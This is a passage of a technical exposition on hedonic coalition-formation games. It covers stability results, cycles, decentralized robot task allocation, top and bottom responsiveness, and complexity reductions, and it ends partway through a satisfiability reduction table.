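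The order of the moves matters, as another of Milchtaich's examples shows. In terms of activities, three agents choose among P, Q and R, and like the following pairs better than anything else:

- agent 1: R1, Q1, Q2, R2
- agent 2: P1, R1, R2, P2
- agent 3: Q1, P1, P2, Q2

Each row of the table shows an assignment and the move that leads to the next row.

| At P | At Q | At R | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
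| 2, 3 | 1 | – | Agent 1 goes from Q1 to R1 |
| 2, 3 | – | 1 | Agent 2 goes from P2 to R2 |
| 3 | – | 1, 2 | Agent 3 goes from P1 to Q1 |
| – | 3 | 1, 2 | Agent 1 goes from R2 to Q2 |
| – | 1, 3 | 2 | Agent 2 goes from R1 to P1 |
| 2 | 1, 3 | – | Agent 3 goes from Q2 to P2 |

The last move leads back to the first row, so the moves can go on forever even though every agent always picks its best available option. Yet the agents could all have their first choices at once, with agent 1 at R, agent 2 at P and agent 3 at Q.

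In each row, a second agent also wants to move, and its move would produce a stable assignment immediately. In the second row, for example, agent 3 could move from P2 to Q1, giving everyone their first choice. If we pick one of the two willing agents at random each time, the chance of still being in the cycle after ten moves is 1 in 1,024. Milchtaich showed more generally that random orders lead to a stable assignment with probability one.

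The cycle depends on vacancies. Agent 1 empties Q in the first row, and agent 3 moves there two rows later. When agents arrive one at a time, no activity falls below its base number during a round, so this kind of cycle cannot occur.

Cycles also require at least three strategies. Suppose a cycle had only two, and consider the moment when the second is most crowded. The agent who has just arrived prefers it, even at its fullest, to returning to the first strategy at its emptiest. This agent never goes back, so the moves can't form a cycle. With a single activity and the outside option, agents with decreasing preferences can therefore move in any order without cycling.

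Milchtaich's theorem is still useful in new settings. *The Complexity of Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Games with Player-Specific Values* (2026) studies contests in which players divide resources among battlefields they value differently. If each player has only one resource, the contest reduces to one of Milchtaich's games, so an equilibrium can be found in polynomial time. The paper also mentions a generalization in which players choose sets of resources. Equilibria still exist and are easy to find if the permitted sets form a matroid, for example when each player may choose any three resources out of ten.

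### Robots that divide up tasks

In robotics, the agents may be hundreds of cheap robots that must divide themselves among a smaller number of tasks. Extra robots often get in each other's way, so it can be reasonable to assume that a robot's own utility falls as more robots join its task. Jang, Shin and Tsourdos (2017) proved in *Anonymous Hedonic Game for Task Allocation in a Large-Scale Multiple Agent System* that a Nash-stable partition exists under this assumption, again by adding agents one at a time.

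Jang and colleagues presented their bound of n(n + 1)/2 iterations as an improvement on a centralized algorithm that Andreas Darmann published in 2015, which takes on the order of n²m iterations for m tasks. Their bound doesn't grow with the number of tasks, although a robot still has to look through all the tasks whenever it makes a decision. Milchtaich had found the same bound two decades earlier, in a paper they don't cite.

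What they added was a protocol that needs no central computer. Each robot keeps its own copy of the current partition, a counter of how often that copy has changed, and a random number drawn at the latest change. All robots start with the outside option. They then repeat these steps:

1. A robot that hasn't yet checked its current copy looks for its best task. If it finds a better one than its own, it records the move in its copy, raises the counter by one and draws a new random number.
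2. It sends its copy, counter and random number to its neighbors in the communication network, and receives theirs.
3. It adopts the copy with the highest counter, using the larger random number to break ties. If this copy came from another robot, it checks its options again.

Many robots may record moves at the same time, but only one of their records is kept. Robots don't need permission to move, which keeps the number of messages down. Jang and colleagues give this as their reason for using Nash stability.

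If robots can communicate only with their neighbors, up to d rounds of messages may pass between one move and the next, where d is the network's diameter, the largest number of links a message may need to cross to get from one robot to another. Jang and colleagues therefore put the total time at the order of dn² steps.

The proof of this bound covers only robots that join one at a time, each after the others have settled. In the protocol, however, all the robots can move from the beginning, and chance decides whose move counts. Jang and colleagues argue that the same bound applies, but Milchtaich's cycle shows that it can't hold for every order of moves.

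Agents can still cycle forever when they all start at the outside option. For example, we can add two agents to the three in the cycle. Agent 4 wants R only if it can be alone there, and agent 5 likes R best, however crowded it is. Agents 1 and 2 now accept one more participant at R than before. If the agents take turns in the order 4, 5, 1, 2, 3, agents 4 and 5 go to R, agent 1 goes to Q, and agents 2 and 3 go to P. On its next turn, agent 4 leaves R because agent 5 is there. Agents 1, 2 and 3 are now in the first row of the table, and they repeat the cycle forever as they keep taking turns.

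The protocol's random numbers will eventually break a cycle like this, but possibly after more than the 15 moves that the bound allows for five agents. The polynomial bound is therefore proved for robots that join one by one, not for the decentralized protocol with arbitrary decreasing preferences. *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026), a paper about assigning weapons to targets, still repeats the stronger claim, crediting Jang and colleagues with both polynomial-time convergence and a fully decentralized algorithm.

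The problem couldn't have shown up in their simulations. The robots at each task shared its reward equally, and a robot's utility was its share minus its own cost of reaching the task. Crowding therefore reduced the share by the same amount for every robot, and the robots' utilities differed only by these fixed costs. *Congestion games with player-specific constants* shows that such games have a potential function, so improving moves can't cycle, whatever order they are made in.

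For such utilities, the protocol needed 1,355, 1,380 and 1,295 moves in three scenarios with 320 robots and five tasks. That is about four moves per robot, and far below the bound of 51,360. In other tests, with 80 to 320 robots and 20 tasks, the robots communicated over sparse networks with average diameters between 36 and 92. They needed three or four extra rounds of messages per move, far fewer than the diameter.

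Jang and colleagues also disrupted missions with 160 robots and 10 tasks by adding or removing up to half of the robots or tasks. The number of extra moves stayed on about the same order as the number of robots. Removing tasks caused more moves than adding them, because every robot assigned to a removed task was left without work. In another test, having up to 80% of the robots out of action at any given step slowed the process but hardly changed the number of moves.

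### How good is the outcome?

A stable partition may still be wasteful. Jang and colleagues measure this by the sum of all the robots' utilities, which, unlike stability, depends on numbers and not just rankings. They proved that every Nash-stable partition achieves at least 50% of the highest possible total if individual utilities never rise with crowding and the total utility of the robots at a task never falls when another robot joins.

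This follows from comparing a stable partition with one that has the highest total utility. Suppose each robot whose task differs between the two stays at its stable task and sends a copy of itself to the other. Every task then has at least as many participants as in the best partition, so the combined total is at least as high as the best total. Each original robot gets at most its stable utility, because its task is no less crowded than before. Each copy gets at most what its robot would get if it alone switched to that task, which is no more than the robot's stable utility. The combined total is therefore at most twice the stable total.

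No higher percentage holds in general. Suppose ten robots can share a task worth 10 in total, and each also has an errand worth 1 to itself and nothing to the others. If all ten share the task, each gets 1, so none gains by leaving, and the total is 10. If one robot did the task and the others ran their errands, the total would be 19. The stable partition achieves 53% of that, and adding more robots brings the percentage as close to 50% as we like.

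Most simulated outcomes were much better. With 12 robots and three tasks, the protocol's total was almost always close to the best possible, across 100 runs for each of two kinds of task. For larger problems, where finding the best partition would take too long, Jang and colleagues calculated the percentage of the best possible total that each outcome was guaranteed to reach. This percentage averaged above roughly 60 to 70%.

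Some tasks need a minimum number of robots, which conflicts with decreasing preferences: if a task needs five robots, the first four achieve nothing. Jang and colleagues address this by giving the robots artificial utilities that make them prefer any task short of robots to any task that has enough. If there are enough robots to meet all the minimums, every stable partition then meets them. However, these partitions are stable only under the artificial preferences. In the paper's example, 100 robots would much rather do either of two tasks than a third that needs five robots, and the five that end up doing the third would leave if they followed their original utilities. The method suits machines whose designer sets their preferences, but not people.

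### When agents want company

Some activities are better with more participants, such as a bus trip whose cost is split among the group. An agent has increasing preferences if, for any fixed activity, it prefers more participants to fewer. Such preferences don't necessarily make stability easier to achieve. Nobody minds a newcomer, but a departure hurts those who stay behind and may cause them to leave as well.

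In *Group Activity Selection Problems* (2017), Darmann and Lang report an example from Darmann's 2015 paper with six agents and three activities that has no Nash-stable assignment. Here it is with a hike, a bus trip and a museum visit. Within each entry, all agents prefer larger groups, and they would rather do nothing than anything that isn't listed.

| Agent | Likes best | Likes next |
|---|---|---|
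| 1 | Bus, with at least 3 | Hike, with any number |
| 2 | Hike, with at least 2 | – |
| 3 | Museum, with at least 3 | Bus, with any number |
| 4 | Bus, with at least 2 | – |
| 5 | Hike, with at least 3 | Museum, with any number |
| 6 | Museum, with at least 2 | – |

Agents 1, 3 and 5 always take part in something, because each has an activity it would do even alone. Suppose agent 1 hikes. Agent 2 then joins the hike, and so does agent 5. Without agent 5, at most two agents will go to the museum, so agent 3 takes the bus, and agent 4 joins it. But then agent 1 leaves the hike to become the third agent on the bus.

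Suppose instead that agent 1 takes the bus, which requires agents 3 and 4 to take it too. Fewer than three people will hike without agent 1, so agent 5 goes to the museum and agent 6 follows. Agent 3 then leaves the bus to become the third person at the museum, so no assignment is stable.

Darmann also proved that deciding whether a stable assignment exists is NP-complete for increasing preferences. The proof reduces exact cover by 3-sets to this problem, using six agents like these for each element. Without agent 6, the other five have a stable assignment: agents 1, 3 and 4 take the bus, agent 5 goes to the museum, and agent 2 does nothing. In the reduction, each agent 6 can be drawn away by an activity that represents a set containing its element, but only if the agents 6 for the set's other two elements also join. All the agents 6 can be drawn away at once exactly when an exact cover exists.

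The difficulty disappears if agents only approve or disapprove of each pair. Darmann and colleagues showed that a Nash-stable assignment then always exists and can be found in polynomial time when preferences are increasing, when they are decreasing, and when all agents' preferences are increasing for some activities and decreasing for the others.

The paper omits the proof, but a short argument works. Let any idle agent join an activity whenever the agent would approve of it at its new size. Agents never leave an activity they approve of, so a newcomer to an activity where more participants are better stays for good. This can happen at most n times. Where fewer are better, the newcomer may push out one member, but only one who tolerates a smaller group than the newcomer does. Consider the sum, over all participants in activities where fewer are better, of the largest group size each tolerates.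 Each arrival at one of these activities raises this sum by at least one, and the sum can't exceed n², so the process ends after at most n² + n arrivals.

Agents can prefer smaller groups for some activities and larger groups for others, but they must all agree on which activities are which. Darmann and Lang give an example with one activity and two agents, in which agent 1 approves of the activity only alone and agent 2 only in company. No assignment is stable because, as in the earlier two-agent pursuit, agent 2 wants to join whenever agent 1 is alone, and agent 1 then wants to leave.

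| Preferences | If agents approve or disapprove | If agents rank all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Decreasing | Stable assignment always exists, polynomial time | Stable assignment always exists, polynomial time |
| Increasing | Stable assignment always exists, polynomial time | May not exist, NP-complete to decide |
| Increasing for some activities, decreasing for the others | Stable assignment always exists, polynomial time | May not exist, NP-complete to decide |
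| Unrestricted | May not exist, NP-complete to decide | May not exist, NP-complete to decide |

Decreasing preferences are the easier case for stability, but increasing preferences are easier for some other goals. For example, an organizer might want as many agents as possible to get one of their k best pairs, without leaving anybody worse off than if they did nothing. *Borda, Condorcet, and Pareto optimality in ordinal group activity selection* summarizes Darmann's earlier results on this problem. It can be solved in polynomial time for any fixed k if preferences are increasing. If they are decreasing, it is polynomial only up to k = 3 and intractable from k = 4 onward.

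An organizer who asks agents for their preferences also has to consider whether they answer honestly. Darmann and colleagues assumed that they do. *Non-obvious Manipulability in the Additively Separable Group Activity Selection Problem* (2026) looks for methods that achieve high total utility while giving agents no obvious reason to lie. One such method repeatedly assigns one or two agents to an unused activity, always choosing the assignment that adds the most to total utility. It is not designed to reach Nash stability, so agents may still want to switch activities.

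## When does wanting the same partners in return guarantee a stable partition?

In the two-agent pursuit, agent 2 wants to be with agent 1, but agent 1 doesn't want to be with agent 2. One way to rule this out is to require that wanting be mutual. Since agents rank whole coalitions, we first have to say which members of a coalition an agent wants. This is always clear under a condition called top responsiveness, and if the wanting is also mutual, a Nash-stable partition exists. With 50 agents, 1,225 comparisons are enough to find one.

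### Choice sets

Alcalde and Revilla introduced top responsiveness in *Researching with Whom?* (2003) to study how researchers form teams. They assumed that in any group, each researcher can identify the people who complement her best.

For a group X that contains agent i, the choice set ch(i, X) is i's favorite among the subsets of X that contain i. Suppose a chemist needs one statistician and one programmer for a project. Statistician s₁ is better than s₂, and programmer p₁ is better than p₂. If all four are available, the chemist's choice set consists of herself, s₁ and p₁. If s₁ is unavailable, it consists of herself, s₂ and p₁.

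An agent's preferences are top responsive if they meet three conditions:

- Uniqueness: in every group X, the agent has exactly one favorite subset.
- Quality: if the agent prefers ch(i, X) to ch(i, Y), it prefers X to Y.
- Size: if ch(i, X) = ch(i, Y) and Y contains all of X and at least one more agent, the agent prefers X.

The chemist would violate uniqueness if the two statisticians were equally good. By the quality condition, she prefers working with s₁ and p₁ to working with s₁ and p₂. By the size condition, she prefers that team of three to a team of four that also includes p₂, who adds nothing to the project and takes some of the credit.

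The quality condition is demanding because it implies that the chemist would rather share s₁ and p₁ with any number of unneeded colleagues than have s₁ and p₂ to herself.

### Choices that are not returned

Top responsiveness restricts each agent separately, and this is not enough for Nash stability. Dimitrov and Sung show this with three agents:

- agent 1: {1} ≻ {1, 2} ∼ {1, 3} ≻ {1, 2, 3}
- agent 2: {2} ≻ {1, 2} ∼ {2, 3} ≻ {1, 2, 3}
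- agent 3: {1, 2, 3} ≻ {1, 3} ∼ {2, 3} ≻ {3}

Here ∼ means indifference. Agents 1 and 2 always choose only themselves, and they prefer smaller coalitions, as the size condition requires. Agent 3 always chooses everyone in the group, and it prefers groups with better choice sets. All three agents are therefore top responsive.

Agents 1 and 2 must each be alone in a Nash-stable partition, because they would leave any larger coalition. Agent 3 is then alone too, but it would rather join agent 1 or agent 2. So no partition is Nash stable. The two-agent pursuit is also top responsive, for the same reasons.

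Agent 3 chooses agents 1 and 2, but neither of them chooses agent 3. Dimitrov and Sung rule this out with a condition called mutuality: for any two agents i and j and any group X that contains both,

i ∈ ch(j, X) if and only if j ∈ ch(i, X).

Suppose two students, 1 and 2, share a supervisor, agent 3. Each student most prefers being in a pair with the supervisor, then being in a group of three, then being in a pair with the other student, and finally being alone. The supervisor most prefers the group of three, then a pair with either student, then being alone. When all three are available, each student chooses the supervisor and the supervisor chooses both students. The students choose each other only when the supervisor is unavailable. Whichever agents are available, every choice is returned.

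Mutuality often fails when agents agree about who is best. If all chemists want the same statistician, and she wants only the best chemist, the other chemists want a partner who does not want them.

### The top covering algorithm

Alcalde and Revilla also gave an algorithm, which Dimitrov and Sung simplified. It resembles the top trading cycles method for exchanging houses, in which each owner points to a favorite house and owners who form a cycle trade. In the coalition algorithm, an agent may point to several others at once.

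Write R for the agents who don't yet have a coalition. At first, R contains everybody.

1. Find each remaining agent's choice set ch(i, R).
2. For each remaining agent, start with its choice set, add the choice sets of everyone in it, and continue until nobody new is added. Call the result the agent's closure.
3. Make a smallest closure into a coalition and remove its members from R.
4. If anyone is left, go back to step 1.

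Alcalde and Revilla give an example with five agents. These are their choices in the first round:

| Agent | Choice set | Closure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1, 2, 3, 4} | {1, 2, 3, 4} |
| 2 | {2, 3} | {2, 3, 4} |
| 3 | {2, 3, 4} | {2, 3, 4} |
| 4 | {2, 3, 4} | {2, 3, 4} |
| 5 | {1, 3, 4, 5} | {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} |

Agent 2 chooses only agent 3, but agent 3 also chooses agent 4, so agent 2's closure has three members. No closure is smaller, so {2, 3, 4} becomes a coalition. Only agents 1 and 5 are left in the second round, and each now chooses the other. The algorithm ends with {2, 3, 4}, {1, 5}.

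This partition is core stable, as Alcalde and Revilla proved for all top-responsive games. It is not Nash stable, because agent 1 likes {1, 2, 3, 4} best and can get it by moving. Mutuality fails here because agent 1 chooses agents 2, 3 and 4, but none of them chooses agent 1.

Mutuality is sufficient for Nash stability but not necessary. In another of their examples, three agents choose each other in a ring:

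- agent 1: {1, 2} ≻ {1, 2, 3} ≻ {1} ≻ {1, 3}
- agent 2: {2, 3} ≻ {1, 2, 3} ≻ {2} ≻ {1, 2}
- agent 3: {1, 3} ≻ {1, 2, 3} ≻ {2, 3} ≻ {3}

No choice is returned when all three are available. The algorithm puts everyone together, which is Nash stable because nobody would rather be alone.

Alcalde and Revilla used this game to study whether agents have a reason to lie about their preferences. The game has a second core-stable partition, {1}, {2, 3}. If an organizer picked that one, agent 3 could claim to prefer being alone to being with agent 2. The only core-stable partition for the reported preferences would then be the one with all three together, which agent 3 truly prefers to {2, 3}. With the top covering algorithm, no agent can gain by reporting false top-responsive preferences, and it is the only method with this property that always selects a core-stable partition.

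### Why mutuality makes the partition stable

Picking a smallest closure matters for the proof. If j belongs to i's closure, then j's closure lies inside i's. When i's closure is a smallest one, j's can't be smaller, so the two are equal. Every member of a new coalition therefore has that coalition as its closure. It follows that each member's choice set from R lies inside its coalition, and that an agent who chooses only itself ends up alone.

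Let i be an agent whose coalition S formed when the remaining agents were R. Agent i can make three kinds of move.

Suppose first that i leaves to be alone. If ch(i, R) = {i}, then i is already alone. Otherwise, by uniqueness, i strictly prefers its choice set to {i}. Its choice set is the same in S as in R, so by the quality condition i prefers S to being alone.

Suppose next that i joins a coalition T formed after S. All members of T were still available when S was formed, so T ∪ {i} is a subset of R, and i's choice set from T ∪ {i} can't be better than its choice set from R. If the two sets differ, the one from R is strictly better, and i prefers S by the quality condition. If they are the same, that set lies in both S and T ∪ {i}, which share only i. So i chooses only itself and is already alone, and by the size condition it prefers staying alone to joining T.

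The last possibility is that i joins a coalition T that formed before S. Agent i was available then, but the members of T all had their choice sets inside T, so none of them chose i. They also don't choose i when the available group is only T ∪ {i}, because their favorite subsets are still available. By mutuality, i chooses none of them, so ch(i, T ∪ {i}) = {i}. By the size condition, i prefers being alone to joining T, and it likes S at least as much as being alone. This completes Dimitrov and Sung's proof that the partition is Nash stable.

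Only the last case uses mutuality, so in any top-responsive game the only Nash deviations from the algorithm's partition are moves to coalitions formed earlier, such as agent 1's move in the five-agent example.

### How many questions are needed?

Suppose we can ask an agent for its choice set from a given group. Each round takes one query per remaining agent and removes at least one agent, so the algorithm needs at most n(n + 1)/2 queries, or 1,275 for 50 agents. Computing the closures takes polynomial time, since it only involves following choices from agent to agent.

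With mutuality, n queries are enough. When a coalition leaves, none of its members has chosen anybody outside it, so nobody outside has chosen any of them. The remaining agents' favorite subsets are still fully available and their choice sets stay the same, as *Existence of Stability in Hedonic Coalition Formation Games* (Aziz and Brandl, 2012) shows in a lemma. The answers from the first round therefore determine the whole partition. If we link any two agents who choose each other when everybody is available, the coalitions are the connected components of this graph, meaning the groups of agents connected by chains of links.

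For example, suppose six agents have the following choice sets:

| Agent | Choice set when all six are available |
|---|---|
| 1 | {1, 2, 3} |
| 2 | {1, 2, 3} |
| 3 | {1, 2, 3, 4} |
| 4 | {3, 4, 5} |
| 5 | {4, 5} |
| 6 | {6} |

Agents 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle, agent 4 is linked to agent 3, and agent 5 is linked to agent 4. The partition is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} and {6}.

These counts give a polynomial-time algorithm only if we can find choice sets quickly. Comparing all subsets with a preference oracle would take far too long, but under top responsiveness we can find out whether j belongs to ch(i, X) by asking whether agent i prefers X or X without j.

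- If j is not in ch(i, X), removing j leaves the choice set unchanged, so i prefers X without j by the size condition.
- If j is in ch(i, X), removing j leaves i with a strictly worse choice set, so i prefers X by the quality condition.

One comparison for each other member of X is therefore enough to find the whole choice set, which takes at most 49 comparisons with 50 agents. Under mutuality, one comparison also determines the link between two agents for both of them, so n(n − 1)/2 comparisons are enough to find a Nash-stable partition. For 50 agents, that is 1,225 questions of the form "Would you rather be with everybody, or with everybody except agent 7?" Without mutuality, the full algorithm takes at most (n − 1)n(n + 1)/3 comparisons, or 41,650 for 50 agents.

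The shortcut works for every top-responsive game, including those with no short description. It relies on top responsiveness, and Aziz and Brandl leave open how hard this property is to test when agents list their acceptable coalitions. If we are unsure that a game is top responsive, we can check the resulting partition directly with at most n(n − 1) further comparisons.

### Moves by several agents at once

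Aziz and Brandl proved that, under top responsiveness and mutuality, the same partition also has a property they call strict strong Nash stability, meaning that no set of agents can regroup, whether among themselves or by joining existing coalitions, so that at least one of them gains and none loses.

Suppose some agents did make such a move. Each mover must still be with everyone in its choice set, since otherwise its new coalition would be worse by the quality condition. Now consider a mover j who is better off. If j's new coalition contained all of its old one, the only possible change would be extra members j didn't choose, which is no improvement. So some members of the old coalition are no longer with j. Since the old coalition was connected, there must be a link between an agent who is still with j and an agent who isn't. These two chose each other and are now apart, so neither can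 be a mover. But agents who don't move stay together if they were together before, which is a contradiction.

Even this partition may not give agents their favorite coalitions. Suppose 50 agents stand in a line and each chooses only its immediate neighbors. They are all connected, so the algorithm puts them in a single coalition. Most agents share it with two agents they chose and 47 they didn't. They stay because, under the quality condition, losing even one chosen partner is worse than being with any number of others.

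### Agents who judge a group by its worst part

Some agents care more about avoiding bad company than about finding good company. Suzuki and Sung introduced a condition for such preferences, which Aziz and Brandl call bottom responsiveness. It uses avoid sets instead of choice sets. An avoid set of agent i in X is one that i likes least among the subsets of X containing i. An agent may have several avoid sets in X.

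Bottom responsiveness requires an agent to prefer coalition X to coalition Y if every avoid set of X is better than every avoid set of Y. It also requires the agent to like X at least as much as Y if the two share an avoid set and X is at least as large. The agent therefore compares coalitions first by their worst part and then by size, favoring larger ones.

In the strong version of the condition, every group has exactly one avoid set, written av(i, X). Mutuality then means that i is in av(j, X) exactly when j is in av(i, X). Aziz and Brandl give this example:

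- agent 1: {1, 3} ≻ {1} ≻ {1, 2, 3} ≻ {1, 2}
- agent 2: {2, 3} ≻ {2} ≻ {1, 2, 3} ≻ {1, 2}
- agent 3: {1, 2, 3} ≻ {1, 3} ∼ {2, 3} ≻ {3}

Agents 1 and 2 avoid each other, and agent 3 avoids nobody. The partition {1, 3}, {2} is Nash stable. Agent 2 would like to be with agent 3 but not if agent 1 is there, and agent 3 is indifferent between staying with agent 1 and joining agent 2.

Strong bottom responsiveness and mutuality together guarantee a Nash-stable partition, and we can find one by starting with every agent alone and letting agents make Nash deviations. At the start, each agent's avoid set in its own coalition contains only that agent. Suppose this still holds at some later point, and agent i now leaves coalition S to join T.

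1. Agent i is now better off than it would be alone. Its avoid set in T ∪ {i} must therefore be {i}, since with any worse avoid set it would rather be alone.
2. Agent i thus avoids nobody in T, and by mutuality nobody in T avoids i. The avoid sets of T's members are still just themselves.
3. The agents left behind in S have fewer companions and nobody new to avoid, so their avoid sets don't change either.
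4. Agent i has the same avoid set before and after the move, so it can have gained only if T ∪ {i} is larger than S.

The move breaks up |S| − 1 pairs of agents who share a coalition and creates |T| new ones. Since T is at least as large as S, the number of such pairs rises by at least one. This number starts at zero and can't exceed n(n − 1)/2, so the process ends in a Nash-stable partition after at most that many moves. For 50 agents, the limit is 1,225 moves, and about three million comparisons are enough even if we check every possible deviation before each move.

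In their own proof, Aziz and Brandl list the coalition sizes of each individually rational partition from largest to smallest and pick the partition whose list comes last in dictionary order. This partition is Nash stable and also withstands joint moves in which every mover gains. It may not withstand moves that leave some movers only as well off as before. In the three-agent example, agent 3 can leave agent 1 for agent 2, which makes agent 2 better off and agent 3 no worse off, and agent 3 can then return to agent 1 with the same effect for agent 1.

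Without mutuality, bottom responsiveness still guarantees an individually stable partition, but not a Nash-stable one.

### Friends and enemies

The simplest preferences covered by these theorems come from *Simple Priorities and Core Stability in Hedonic Games* (Dimitrov, Borm and colleagues, 2006). Each agent regards every other agent as either a friend or an enemy. Under appreciation of friends, an agent prefers the coalition with more friends and breaks ties in favor of the one with fewer enemies. Under aversion to enemies, it applies the same two criteria in the opposite order.

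Appreciation of friends is top responsive, and an agent's choice set is itself and its friends in the group. Aversion to enemies is strongly bottom responsive, since an agent's avoid set is itself and its enemies in the group. In both cases, mutuality means that friendship is mutual. *Enemies and Friends in Hedonic Games* (Dimitrov and Sung, 2004) had already proved that a Nash-stable partition exists in both cases when friendship is mutual. Existence also follows from Bogomolnaia and Jackson's theorem on symmetric additive utilities, because an agent can give each friend n points and each enemy −1 under appreciation of friends, or each friend 1 point and each enemy −n under aversion to enemies.

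The two rules can lead to different partitions. Suppose the links among the six agents above are friendships and unlinked agents are enemies. Under appreciation of friends, the top covering algorithm returns {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, {6}, which puts agent 5 with one friend and three enemies. Under aversion to enemies, agent 5 would rather be alone than in that coalition, and {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5}, {6} is Nash stable. Agents 3 and 4 are friends, but neither will join the other's coalition because it contains an enemy.

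*Individual Rationality in Constrained Hedonic Games* (2026) distinguishes the two preference models by which coalitions an agent finds at least as good as being alone. Under appreciation of friends, a coalition qualifies if it contains at least one friend or no enemies. Under aversion to enemies, it must contain no enemies.

If friendship need not be mutual, neither guarantee holds. Brandt, Bullinger and Tappe (2023) proved in *Single-Agent Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games* that deciding whether a Nash-stable partition exists is then NP-complete under either rule.

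Chen, Csáji and colleagues (2022), in *Hedonic Games With Friends, Enemies, and Neutrals*, looked for easier cases under appreciation of friends. Deciding whether a Nash-stable partition exists remains NP-complete even if each agent has few friends and is a friend to few others. It becomes easy if friendships never form a cycle, as can happen when authors follow only those more prominent than themselves. A Nash-stable partition then exists only if nobody has friends. Otherwise, there must be an agent who has friends, none of whom has friends. In a stable partition those friends would each be alone, but then the agent would want to join one of them.

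Chen and colleagues also allow agents to be neutral toward each other, so a neutral member makes a coalition neither better nor worse. This violates top responsiveness, because an agent may have several equally good favorite subsets. The connected components of the friendship graph are still Nash stable if friendship is mutual. An agent with friends would lose all of them by moving, and an agent without friends is already alone and has no friends to join.

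Under aversion to enemies, mutual friendship makes it easy to find a Nash-stable partition but not a core-stable one. In a core-stable partition, no agent shares a coalition with an enemy, so every coalition is a group of mutual friends. The largest coalition must be as large as any group of mutual friends in the game, since otherwise the members of a larger group would all gain by forming it. Finding a core-stable partition therefore requires finding a largest group of mutual friends, which is NP-hard.

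A Nash-stable partition can separate agents who would all be better off together. Suppose four agents are all friends with one another, each has one other friend outside the group, and any two agents who aren't friends are enemies. If each of the four forms a pair with its outside friend, the partition is Nash stable, because anyone who switched to another pair would join an enemy. The four would all prefer to be together, but none of them can form that group by moving alone.

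## What can be computed when agents rank one another?

Dividing the other agents into friends and enemies leaves out that an agent may like some friends better than others. A full ranking includes this and is still short, since with 50 agents each one ranks 49 others. But agents choose between coalitions, so we need a rule that turns a ranking of individuals into a ranking of coalitions. Under one such rule, we can find a Nash-stable partition by doing little more than identifying each agent's favorite, but under others, deciding whether such a partition exists is NP-complete.

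### Three ways to judge a coalition

An agent likes another if it prefers being in a pair with that agent to being alone. It finds the other unacceptable if it prefers being alone. It may also be indifferent between the two. Three rules extend such a ranking to larger coalitions:

- Best-member preferences: the agent judges a coalition by its best other member and breaks ties in favor of the smaller coalition.
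- Worst-member preferences: the agent judges a coalition by its worst other member.
- Best-member preferences with spoilers: the agent judges a coalition by its best other member, but a single unacceptable member makes the whole coalition worse than being alone.

Cechlárová and Romero-Medina introduced the first two rules in 2001, and Aziz and colleagues added the third. Their example is an agent 1 who likes agent 2 best, then agent 3, and finds agent 4 unacceptable. The three rules give it these rankings:

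| Rule | Agent 1's ranking of coalitions |
|---|---|
| Best member | {1, 2} ≻ {1, 2, 3} ∼ {1, 2, 4} ≻ {1, 2, 3, 4} ≻ {1, 3} ≻ {1, 3, 4} ≻ {1} ≻ {1, 4} |
| Worst member | {1, 2} ≻ {1, 2, 3} ∼ {1, 3} ≻ {1} ≻ all coalitions with agent 4 |
| Best member with spoilers | {1, 2} ∼ {1, 2, 3} ≻ {1, 3} ≻ {1} ≻ all coalitions with agent 4 |

Under the first rule, agent 1 accepts being with agent 4 as long as agent 2 is there too, and even prefers {1, 2, 4} to {1, 3}. Without the tie-break by size, this rule would be trivial, because no agent could do better than a coalition of everybody.

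If nobody finds anybody unacceptable, the other two rules are easy. Putting everybody together is then Nash stable, since nobody would rather be alone.

### An algorithm for best-member preferences

Suppose agents have best-member preferences, and each agent who likes anybody has a single favorite. Aziz and colleagues gave an algorithm that finds a Nash-stable partition or shows that none exists:

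1. Put every agent who likes nobody in a coalition of its own. Call these agents loners.
2. Put all the other agents together.
3. If any of them has a favorite among the loners, report that no Nash-stable partition exists. Otherwise, return the partition.

This works partly because every Nash-stable partition puts each loner in a coalition of its own. If a loner had company, its best companion would be either unacceptable or only as good as being alone. In the second case the tie goes to the smaller coalition, so the loner would rather be alone either way.

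Suppose that agent j has a favorite f among the loners. In a Nash-stable partition, f would have to be alone, but then j would gain by joining f. So no partition is Nash stable.

If no favorite is a loner, each agent in the large coalition is with its favorite. If it left, it would lose its favorite, and it likes no other agent as much. The loners already have the coalition they like best. The partition is therefore Nash stable.

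For example, suppose four agents like the following others and find everybody else unacceptable:

| Agent | Likes, best first |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 4 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 4 | Nobody |

Agent 4 is the only loner and nobody's favorite, so {1, 2, 3}, {4} is Nash stable. Agent 1 likes agent 4 but would have to leave agent 2 to join it. If agent 1 preferred agent 4 to agent 2, no partition would be stable, because agent 1 would pursue agent 4 as in the two-agent game.

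If the rankings are written out, the algorithm reads only the top of each list, so it runs in linear time. A preference oracle is also enough. Agent i can find its favorite by comparing pairs such as {i, j} and {i, k}, then comparing the best pair with being alone. This takes n − 1 comparisons per agent, or 2,450 in total for 50 agents, and also reveals any ties for first place.

The algorithm works even when an agent wants another that doesn't want it back. When rankings have no ties, an agent's choice set contains only itself and its favorite among those available, if it likes any of them, so wants would be mutual only if every agent were its favorite's favorite. In the example, agents 1, 2 and 3 like each other in a ring, and their coalition is still stable.

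The same kind of partition can be stable when agents count their friends. In the games that Chen and colleagues studied under appreciation of friends, agents without friends must also be alone. Putting all the other agents in one coalition is Nash stable if each of them with a friend among the loners also has at least two friends in the large coalition, because joining a loner would leave such an agent with only one friend.

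If agents can veto newcomers, a stable partition always exists under best-member preferences, even with tied favorites. Aziz and colleagues find one by starting with the same partition and repeatedly removing from the large coalition any agent who likes nobody still in it. Each removed agent is then alone and would veto any agent who was removed later or stayed in the coalition. In the unstable version of the example, this gives {1, 2, 3}, {4}. Agent 1 still wants to join agent 4, but agent 4 can now refuse.

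### How one unacceptable member makes the problem hard

For the other two rules, Aziz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a Nash-stable partition exists is NP-complete. Their proof translates the satisfiability problem into a game with one agent for each clause, each variable and each negated variable, plus two more that we can call True and False.

Take the formula (p or q) and (¬p or ¬q), and let X and Y be the agents for its two clauses. The game has eight agents:

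| Agent | Likes | Finds as good as being alone | Finds unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, for "p or q" | True, ¬p, ¬q | Y | False, p, q |
| Y, for "¬p or ¬q" | True, p, q | X | False, ¬p, ¬q |
| p | – | True, False, q, ¬q | ¬p, X, Y |
| ¬p | – | True, False, q, ¬q | p, X, Y |
| q | – | True, False, p, ¬p | ¬q, X, Y |
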